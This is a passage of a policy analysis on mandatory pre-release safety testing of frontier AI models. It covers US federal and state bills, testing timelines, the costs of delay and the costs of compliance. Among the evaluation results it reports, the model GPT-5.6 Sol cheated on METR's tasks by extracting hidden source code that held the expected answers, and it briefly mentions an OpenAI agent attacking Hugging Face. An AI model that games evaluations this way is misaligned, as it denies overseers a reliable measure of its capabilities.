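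Even so, the government can test many of the leading models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI systems, made pre-deployment testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Government testers may have classified knowledge of what attackers can do, which no developer could easily match. But the agreements are voluntary, and the companies that most need outside testing may be the least likely to agree to it.

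The administration was willing to impose binding requirements for other purposes. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. The directive did not set any standard for how developers should test the models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would go further than any of the three state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. In their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that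 keeps America competitive".

The first requirements for large developers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are similar to those in Illinois. Developers would have to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and undergo a yearly independent audit. The auditor would check whether the developer complies with its own framework, and would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

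Unlike the state laws, the bill would have a regulator decide what a framework must contain. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", and would have to review them every year. These regulations would have to address each element of a framework, including how the company assesses whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could require tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning in every serious test, or could require only that each framework include a section on testing. The bill itself sets no minimum for elicitation effort, but it is the only one of these federal or enacted state measures that gives a regulator a clear way to set one.

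The very largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the developer chooses its own verifier, which then reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Beyond auditing compliance, the verifier must judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could therefore find the invented developer's single-attempt test inadequate even if the company had fully followed its framework.

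Several provisions give verifiers reasons to be thorough. To get a licence, they must submit their benchmarks and methods and explain how they will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technical progress makes those methods obsolete, or if models they verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to carry out. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. However, the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so a careless verifier would be at greater risk of action by the regulator than of being sued by victims.

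None of this would make a launch wait for a verifier's approval, so a company could still release a model that nobody outside the company had tested. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one.

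### AB 1 and a spending minimum

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan returned to the subject with AB 1. Her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53, which had mainly required companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Her office notes that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

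AB 1 would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and again before release. Large developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to obtain information about one. In *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He adds that its threshold for training compute would be a tenth of SB 53's.

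This measure would be the first of the state measures since SB 1047 to require risk assessment directly, rather than leave it as something a company describes in its framework. The official summary specifies when the assessment must happen, but gives no number of days or staff and no standard for elicitation. An evaluator inside the company could object to a weak test, but the effect would depend on the evaluator's powers.

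A companion bill introduced on the same day, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, comes closer to an input rule. According to Mowshowitz, it would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the computing power that companies can devote to AI research. A company might meet a general spending minimum by hiring guards for its data centres, so the bill wouldn't necessarily lead to more elicitation. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, for fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation.

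The politics have shifted since 2025. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring both bills, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed them, speaking only for themselves. The bills could still lose provisions before they reach the governor, as SB 53 lost its audit requirement.

### Can Washington override the states?

No federal statute yet displaces the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state rules. As of August 2026, KPMG thought it unclear whether the executive order would lead to challenges against the California, New York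 or Illinois laws.

The June discussion draft would have blocked state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The administration might not have welcomed federal rules in exchange. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

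The FRONTIER Act's version covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause is aimed at, though the word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive.

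LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

If a later Congress passed the same wording, AB 1 might survive only in part. The clause on third-party verification covers any state requirement to give outsiders access to a model for an evaluation, which would seem to rule out embedded evaluators. A duty on developers to do their own testing doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas. Developers could reply that the clause preserving state power over how people use AI applies only where states put no substantive obligations on developers over evaluation or release. If the wording were read narrowly, a state could still require a minimum level of elicitation effort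 but could not send in an independent evaluator to check it.

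## How long would a minimum hold up a release?

When a model is ready to test, its developer usually still has other work to do before launch, such as training the model further, building safeguards or setting up servers. The required testing delays the launch only if it can't run alongside that work or finishes after it.

### Calculating the delay

Counting in business days:

added delay = max(0, required testing + fixes and retests − time between the first testable version and the planned launch)

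The "max(0, …)" is there because testing that finishes early doesn't bring the launch forward. Suppose a rule requires 20 business days of testing, the Code's example figure, and the testers find nothing that needs fixing. The delay then depends on how early the first testable version is ready. The last column adds a five-day retest of the final version, because developers often keep changing a model while others test it.

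| First testable version ready | Delay from 20 days of testing | Delay with a five-day retest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before launch | 0 days | 0 days |
| 15 days before launch | 5 days | 10 days |
| 5 days before launch | 15 days | 20 days |

The zero in the last column is correct only if the final version is ready in time for the retest. If engineers finish it two days before launch, a five-day retest delays the launch by three days, even though the main test ended long before. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model a week before launch, but it then gives up a week of improvements.

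The planned launch in the formula is the date the developer would have chosen without the rule, which may already leave time for testing. If the developer would have tested its first usable version for 15 days anyway, that version must exist at least 15 days before the planned launch. A 20-day rule could then add at most five days, plus any extra retesting, rather than the full 20.

Updates to a released model may have less slack than launches. Under the Code, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must complete a full assessment before it ships a change big enough to undermine its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could all have that effect. Since the company can reuse earlier work, the new testing might take only a few days. But if engineers would otherwise have shipped the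 update almost as soon as they finished it, nearly all of those days would be delay.

### How long outside testers get now

Developers rarely publish the date a model first became testable, but they sometimes disclose how long outside evaluators had with it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects these figures from system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) and evaluators' own reports. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list covers only models with a published duration, so it may not represent the whole industry.

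The table shows the entries for 2025 and 2026. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its development. The conversions to business days ignore public holidays.

| Model | Outside tester | Reported time | In business days | Version tested, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | about 5 | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | Mostly a single week | about 5 | – |
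| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 | – |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | Three weeks | about 15 | More than one checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | under 5 | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | Two weeks | about 10 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | about 6 | – |
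| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | about 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints |

None of these windows reached the Code's figure of 20 business days. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators generally got "days rather than weeks", though their time ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

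GPT-5 came closest. METR received access four weeks (20 business days) before the release, although its evaluation took only three weeks. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. The figures may measure different things, since an evaluator can receive a model a week before it starts serious work, or lose access between checkpoints. The access was also fairly deep, as outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, and at least one could use a version without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests.

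The best-known report on testing times is a Financial Times story from April 2025, which said OpenAI had cut them sharply. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups recently had just days to run their evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model that testers had only days to evaluate.

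That account doesn't quite fit the published record for o3. OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, and METR says three weeks. Perhaps METR got more time than the people who spoke to the newspaper. The six months for GPT-4 may not be comparable either. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4 launched, but miclchen found no figure for how long any of them had the model. Still, OpenAI clearly had a testable GPT-4 long before launch, so a 20-day requirement would probably not have delayed it.

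Testing times haven't fallen steadily since then. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5 six months later, and the shortest time in the table is Anthropic's.

A short testing window can leave a developer without findings from an outside evaluator. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

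More time doesn't guarantee a usable result, as METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) had good access, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

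This affects the first term in the formula. Under an input rule, METR's work would count towards the required days whether or not it produced a reliable number. An outcome rule that required a robust measurement could have delayed the launch until METR had repaired its tasks or written new ones, and nobody could have predicted how long that would take. The objection about delay is therefore stronger against an outcome rule, at least one with no provision for tests that fail.

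### What 20 days would have done to recent launches

For five of the models, the dates are precise enough to apply the formula. Suppose outsiders had to test each one for 20 business days, starting on the first known date of outside access, with no retest. GPT-5 would have launched on time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have slipped by 9 business days, if its launch date is taken to be the date of METR's report. The delay would have been 12 business days for Claude Opus 4.6, 13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A five-day retest would add five business days for each model, including GPT-5.

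These figures treat the day outsiders got the model as the day it became testable, so they probably overstate the delays. Developers' own staff must have had working versions earlier, and could have shared them. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which it described as "fairly short notice". If a reasonable snapshot existed three weeks earlier, sharing it then could have avoided the whole delay. OpenAI shared snapshots of GPT-4o early in 2024, and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) used them from early March, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May.

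Testers with early access may get a snapshot that differs from the model that customers get. They can use it to build and debug their experiments, which is often the slow part, but they would still have to repeat the important ones on the final version. A developer that wants to keep its launch date therefore does best to share a rough version early and the final one at least a few days before release.

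The gaps between launches are longer than the required test. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the gaps were 40 and 53 weekdays. A 20-day test would have taken up half of the shorter gap. If each model had come out three weeks late, users would have stayed three weeks behind, but the delay wouldn't have grown with each release. This assumes that testing one model didn't slow work on the next.

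### Too few evaluators

The lag could grow if developers have to wait for someone to do the testing. In the formula, any wait is added to the required days. Suppose three developers bring their models to the same evaluator in the same week, and the evaluator can test only one at a time. Each test takes 20 business days, so the last developer waits 40 days for its test to start and gets its result on day 60. If it had planned to launch after 30 days, it is 30 days late, although the rule required only 20 days of testing.

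Launches bunch together. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later. METR tested the first model and the UK institute tested the second, so neither developer had to wait for the other, but a rule that sent both to the same few evaluators could have created a queue.

One model may also need several evaluators. METR's GPT-5 report covered threats related to the model's autonomy, but not biological weapons or other misuse. SecureBio tests for biological risks. The Code requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the particular risk, so a developer can't hire whichever team is free.

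METR has published fewer reports on individual models recently. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports produced with developers in 2025 and two in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR also carried out two broader risk assessments in 2026, so this is partly a change in the kind of work it does. It accepts model access and usage credits for these evaluations but not payment, so more demand from developers wouldn't bring in money to hire more testers, as it would at a commercial laboratory.

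Government testers add capacity, at least in the United States. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The UK institute has recently had less work than it could handle. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, a week after the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later in September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. So an experienced evaluator can have staff available while developers go without its tests.

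California is trying to build up the profession of AI evaluator. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and what should count as an adequate audit. A registry should make it quicker to find a tester, but strict standards might slow the search at first if few teams meet them.

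Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators were worried about losing future access, and she asked what they might avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Such an evaluator may also hesitate to ask for two more weeks of testing. The windows in the table could reflect what developers were prepared to offer more than what testers thought they needed. If the law set a minimum, evaluators would not have to ask for it.

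Some of the waiting comes from paperwork rather than a shortage of people. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on confidentiality, security and the type of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards to shorten these negotiations, and a dedicated contact at the developer to coordinate the work. Developers could arrange both long before a model is ready.

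The Code exempts companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, which limits the delay a shortage could cause. The exemption may not apply if a suitable evaluator agrees to do the work but can't start until after the planned launch. The company could claim the exemption because it had failed to appoint an evaluator in time, but the AI Office could reply that it should have waited or booked earlier. If the AI Office is right, the length of the delay would depend on when the evaluator could start.

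### Waiting for the government

Government review can add its own delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the voluntary framework in President Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. The government then asks for up to 30 days with such a model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure.

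The length of that window was disputed. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Those limits are roughly 64 and 10 business days, and the final 30 days is about 21. If a developer's model were ready 30 business days before its planned release to partners, the signed order would not delay that release, but a full 90-day review would have delayed it by about 34 business days. The final window is close to the Code's 20-day example, so a developer could in principle let officials and independent evaluators test the same version at the same time.

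The 30-day limit covers only the period before trusted partners get the model. The public may have to wait longer than the partners, as it did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, that it was starting with a small group of partners at the US government's request and planned a general release "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. If the general release came with it, the public waited 13 days after the preview. METR published its findings on the final checkpoint on the day of the preview, so a minimum period for METR's evaluation would not explain those 13 days.

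Outsiders can't check whether officials work to a timetable. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding an independent assessor between developers and the deciding agencies. It accepts that this would take extra time, but considers the delay manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have the staff, contracts and secure facilities.

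Developers can still refuse to wait. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. If Congress made the review compulsory and set no deadline, a developer would have no figure to put into the formula for required testing, and a slow or understaffed agency could delay a launch indefinitely.

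## What does a delayed release cost, and who bears it?

While a finished model waits for testing, its developer loses sales, and customers go without the new model's improvements over the one they already use. The developer may also lose ground to rivals that didn't have to wait, and if those rivals are abroad, its country may too. These losses overlap, and other companies gain part of what the developer loses.

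### Lost sales and lost benefits

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a launch slips by a month. Customers would have spent $100 million on the new model that month. Instead they spend $60 million on the developer's older model and $25 million on a rival's model, and keep the remaining $15 million.

| During that month | Launch on time | Launch a month late |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI is worth to customers | $130m | $105m |
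| What customers pay for it | $100m | $85m |
| What it costs to run the models | $40m | $34m |
| Worth to customers minus running costs | $90m | $71m |

The developer's revenue falls by $40 million, but $25 million of that goes to the rival. Customers' net benefit, which is what the AI is worth to them minus what they pay, falls from $30 million to $20 million. The two companies together take in $15 million less but save $6 million in running costs, so they lose $9 million. The combined loss to customers and companies is $19 million, less than half of the developer's lost revenue.

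Lost revenue can also understate the cost. Suppose the new model would have been worth $200 million to customers at the same price, perhaps because it could do engineering work that no existing model could. The same month's delay would then cost $89 million in total. The cost would be higher still if the model would also have helped people who never pay for it, such as patients who need a drug it helped to find. The social cost depends mainly on how much better the new model is than the next-best one, and sales figures don't measure that.

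When competition is close, a delay hurts the developer more and its customers less. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose a third of it if it alone had to wait a month. Its customers would lose less, because they could already buy something nearly as good. If every developer had to wait a month, the leader would keep its lead, but all customers would get better models a month later.

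To comply with the export control directive of 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone but kept its older models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. During those 19 days, customers who didn't want to use Anthropic's older models could buy from a rival.

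A withdrawal probably costs more per day than a late launch, because it breaks products that customers have already built and can make them doubt the supplier. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the episode in its share sale prospectus and warned that similar measures could cause "significant reputational harm". A developer that plans for a fixed testing period can avoid most of that damage by not promising an earlier date.

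### Late fixes and weaker safeguards

A delay can also make people less safe. Newer models often have better protection against misuse, and while a new model is in testing, customers keep using older ones that are easier to abuse. Anthropic said that outside and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch and had found them substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. If that is right, people relied on weaker safeguards for as long as Fable 5 was unavailable.

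But those older models were also less capable. A new release improves safety only if its safeguards have improved more than its dangerous abilities have grown, and a developer can't know that without eliciting those abilities. The objection is more convincing when the new version mainly fixes a security flaw and is no more capable than the old one.

The Code already allows many such fixes without a full new assessment. A patch that makes a model refuse more hacking requests, for example, wouldn't normally undermine the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. But if the developer puts the patch into a major upgrade, the whole package has to wait. The developer could release the patch separately, but that takes extra engineering work and may not be possible if the improvement comes from the new model's training.

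A model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities can help companies repair them, so delaying its release could leave systems exposed for longer, particularly if attackers already have a comparable tool. A rule can reduce this risk by letting selected defenders use the model before the general release, as the US government's voluntary framework does with its trusted partners. Small firms and volunteer software maintainers would still have to wait unless they were also selected.

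### Competition with China

Companies and governments fear falling behind if they slow down alone. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so, and they want an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately.

A testing rule reaches only companies that sell where it applies. The EU's AI Act covers a Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU, but not one that sells only elsewhere. If Chinese companies could launch sooner in markets outside the EU, they might win customers there and spend the revenue on their next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for mandatory testing but rejects a pause in AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

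The share of the US lead that a minimum would use up depends on how long that lead is. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That fits a January 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at about three months.

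Even if all 20 business days in the Code's example (about four weeks) became delay, they would use up 8% to 15% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, or about a third of a three-month lead over open-weight models. Most of the recent launch delays estimated above were shorter. A rival open-weight model could attract customers who are tired of waiting, which also matters for safety because users can remove the model's safeguards.

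These percentages probably overstate the loss, because the developer can continue its research while outsiders test a model, using the model internally and starting to train its successor. Releasing a model can also help rivals, who may train their own models on its outputs (distillation). Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, a later US release might slow Chinese developers too.

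The competition argument is much stronger against a rule that bars developers from using a model internally until they have tested it. AI companies increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones, so a wait before internal use could slow research. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days at that stage to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock calculated the effect of such waits with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Researchers could keep working with the best deployed model, which was only slightly behind, and this limited the delay. But the total delay was still at least twice as long as the wait, so a repeated four-week test before internal use might cause a delay of more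 than four weeks.

If Chinese developers didn't wait, 126 days would be between a third and two-thirds of the lead that Amodei describes. The comparison is rough because today's lead may not last until superintelligence arrives and the forecasts are very uncertain. A rule could avoid most of the harm from delay by letting a developer use the model under supervision while testing continues. The effect of California's AB 1 on research would depend on the length of its assessment before internal use.

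People who disagree about slowing AI development still allow for a short test. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers concerns about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation and thinks coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition, but calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise".

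In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy could provide more time without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. A common rule for American companies would help protect their commercial advantage, but it would do less to protect the national lead unless China also slowed down or the United States found other ways to hold China back.

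### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

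The AI Futures Project expects the delay to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median setback of two to three days from the group's forecasting model, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research, so it can presumably start that run in January with better methods than it had in November.

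The group estimates that a shorter pause could matter more if it applied to internal use. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

This was a training delay, so we can learn little from it about the cost of testing before release. It kept no finished model from customers, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models remain available. Customers will feel the delay if Anthropic releases the new model six weeks later as a result, but the company may make up some of that time. A testing rule applies after training, when the company has already paid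 for it and has a model to sell.

The case does show that a leading developer was willing to give up some speed for safety. Rojas reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, which could slow it more than the later start. Some readers were suspicious, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

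Investors don't seem to have treated the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. This is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, because Amodei announced several other measures and some legislative proposals at the same time, and the shares may have risen for unrelated reasons.

### Evidence from drug approval

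Economists have studied the drawbacks of mandatory testing in medicine for half a century. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence, so patients may suffer if the agency approves a good drug late or approves a dangerous one.

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined a 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, far below his prediction. He then used sales data to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and subtracted what patients saved by not buying ineffective ones. He concluded that the law had hurt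 patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

That calculation attributes the whole shortfall to the law, although the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Much of the loss came from drugs that companies never launched. The law required long, expensive clinical trials, which could make a drug not worth developing. A few weeks of elicitation is less likely to make a company abandon a model it has already paid to train.

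Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, looked more directly at delay. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund extra FDA reviewers, and the agency commits to decision deadlines. The researchers estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market as a result, and used sales data to value the earlier access. They put the combined gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 a year.

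The estimate of harm is deliberately high because it includes all the damage done by drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, as if the faster reviews had caused all of it. That damage was about 56,000 years of life, so the benefits of speed were at least 2.5 times as large. However, the benefit figure is converted from dollars and includes company profits, so it isn't a count of patients who actually lived longer. The harm figure also leaves out side effects from drugs that stayed on sale.

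The FDA's deadlines may have caused problems of their own. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

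Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The drugs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Reviewers might take longer over drugs with worrying data, and those drugs might have had more safety problems whenever they were approved. FDA staff also disputed some of the study's data.

The two 2008 studies are compatible. The 1992 law added both reviewers and deadlines, and the extra reviewers could have produced much of the useful speed while the deadlines led to some rushed decisions. In AI testing, the closest thing to an FDA deadline is the developer's planned launch date, which can push testers to finish early. A mandated minimum has the opposite effect because it sets the earliest date testing can end. The drug evidence gives some support to paying for more evaluators, which would shorten queues without shortening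 the tests.

Losses from drug delays are a poor guide to the size of losses from AI delays. A patient may have no other treatment and may die before a new drug arrives, while most AI users can keep using an older model. Drug reviews have often taken a year or more, compared with weeks for the AI tests discussed here. But AI models improve much faster than medicines, so customers may lose more with each month of delay.

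A drug's side effects fall mostly on the people who take it, most of whom hope to benefit, but if someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer may never have used the model. Regulators can take a dangerous drug off the market, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. Philipson and colleagues could estimate the harm of faster reviews from withdrawn drugs, but there is no comparable record for open-weight models.

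## What does compliance cost, and does it favour large developers?

Testing costs money even when it doesn't delay a release. Developers rarely say what they spend on an evaluation, so an estimate has to start from the prices of its parts.

### The bill for one evaluation

IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2026 what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need to carry out all its tasks. It put the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other running costs.

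Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the computing costs of public benchmarks. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 a model. Single runs are noisy, so the article uses eight for a statistically credible result, which would cost about $36,000 for one model. Testing that model with ten combinations of tools and scaffolds, eight runs each, would cost about $356,000.

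Tests for cyber or biological risks also need specialists. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) puts the market rate for a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour.

The table combines these prices with assumed team sizes. The three months for the developer's own staff include building and debugging the tests.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
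|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 20 people for three months | $1.75m |
| Computing power | 9 benchmarks, 10 set-ups, 8 runs each | $0.36m |
| Specialists | 10 people for 160 hours each | $0.24m |
| External evaluator | 10 people for two months | $0.58m |
| Total | | about $2.9m |

IFP based its salary figure on government pay and warns that senior researchers would need more. If both the developer's staff and the external evaluator's cost twice as much, the total rises to about $5.3 million. A much smaller job of five people working for a month, roughly the effort METR envisages in its guidelines, would cost about $146,000 at IFP's rate.

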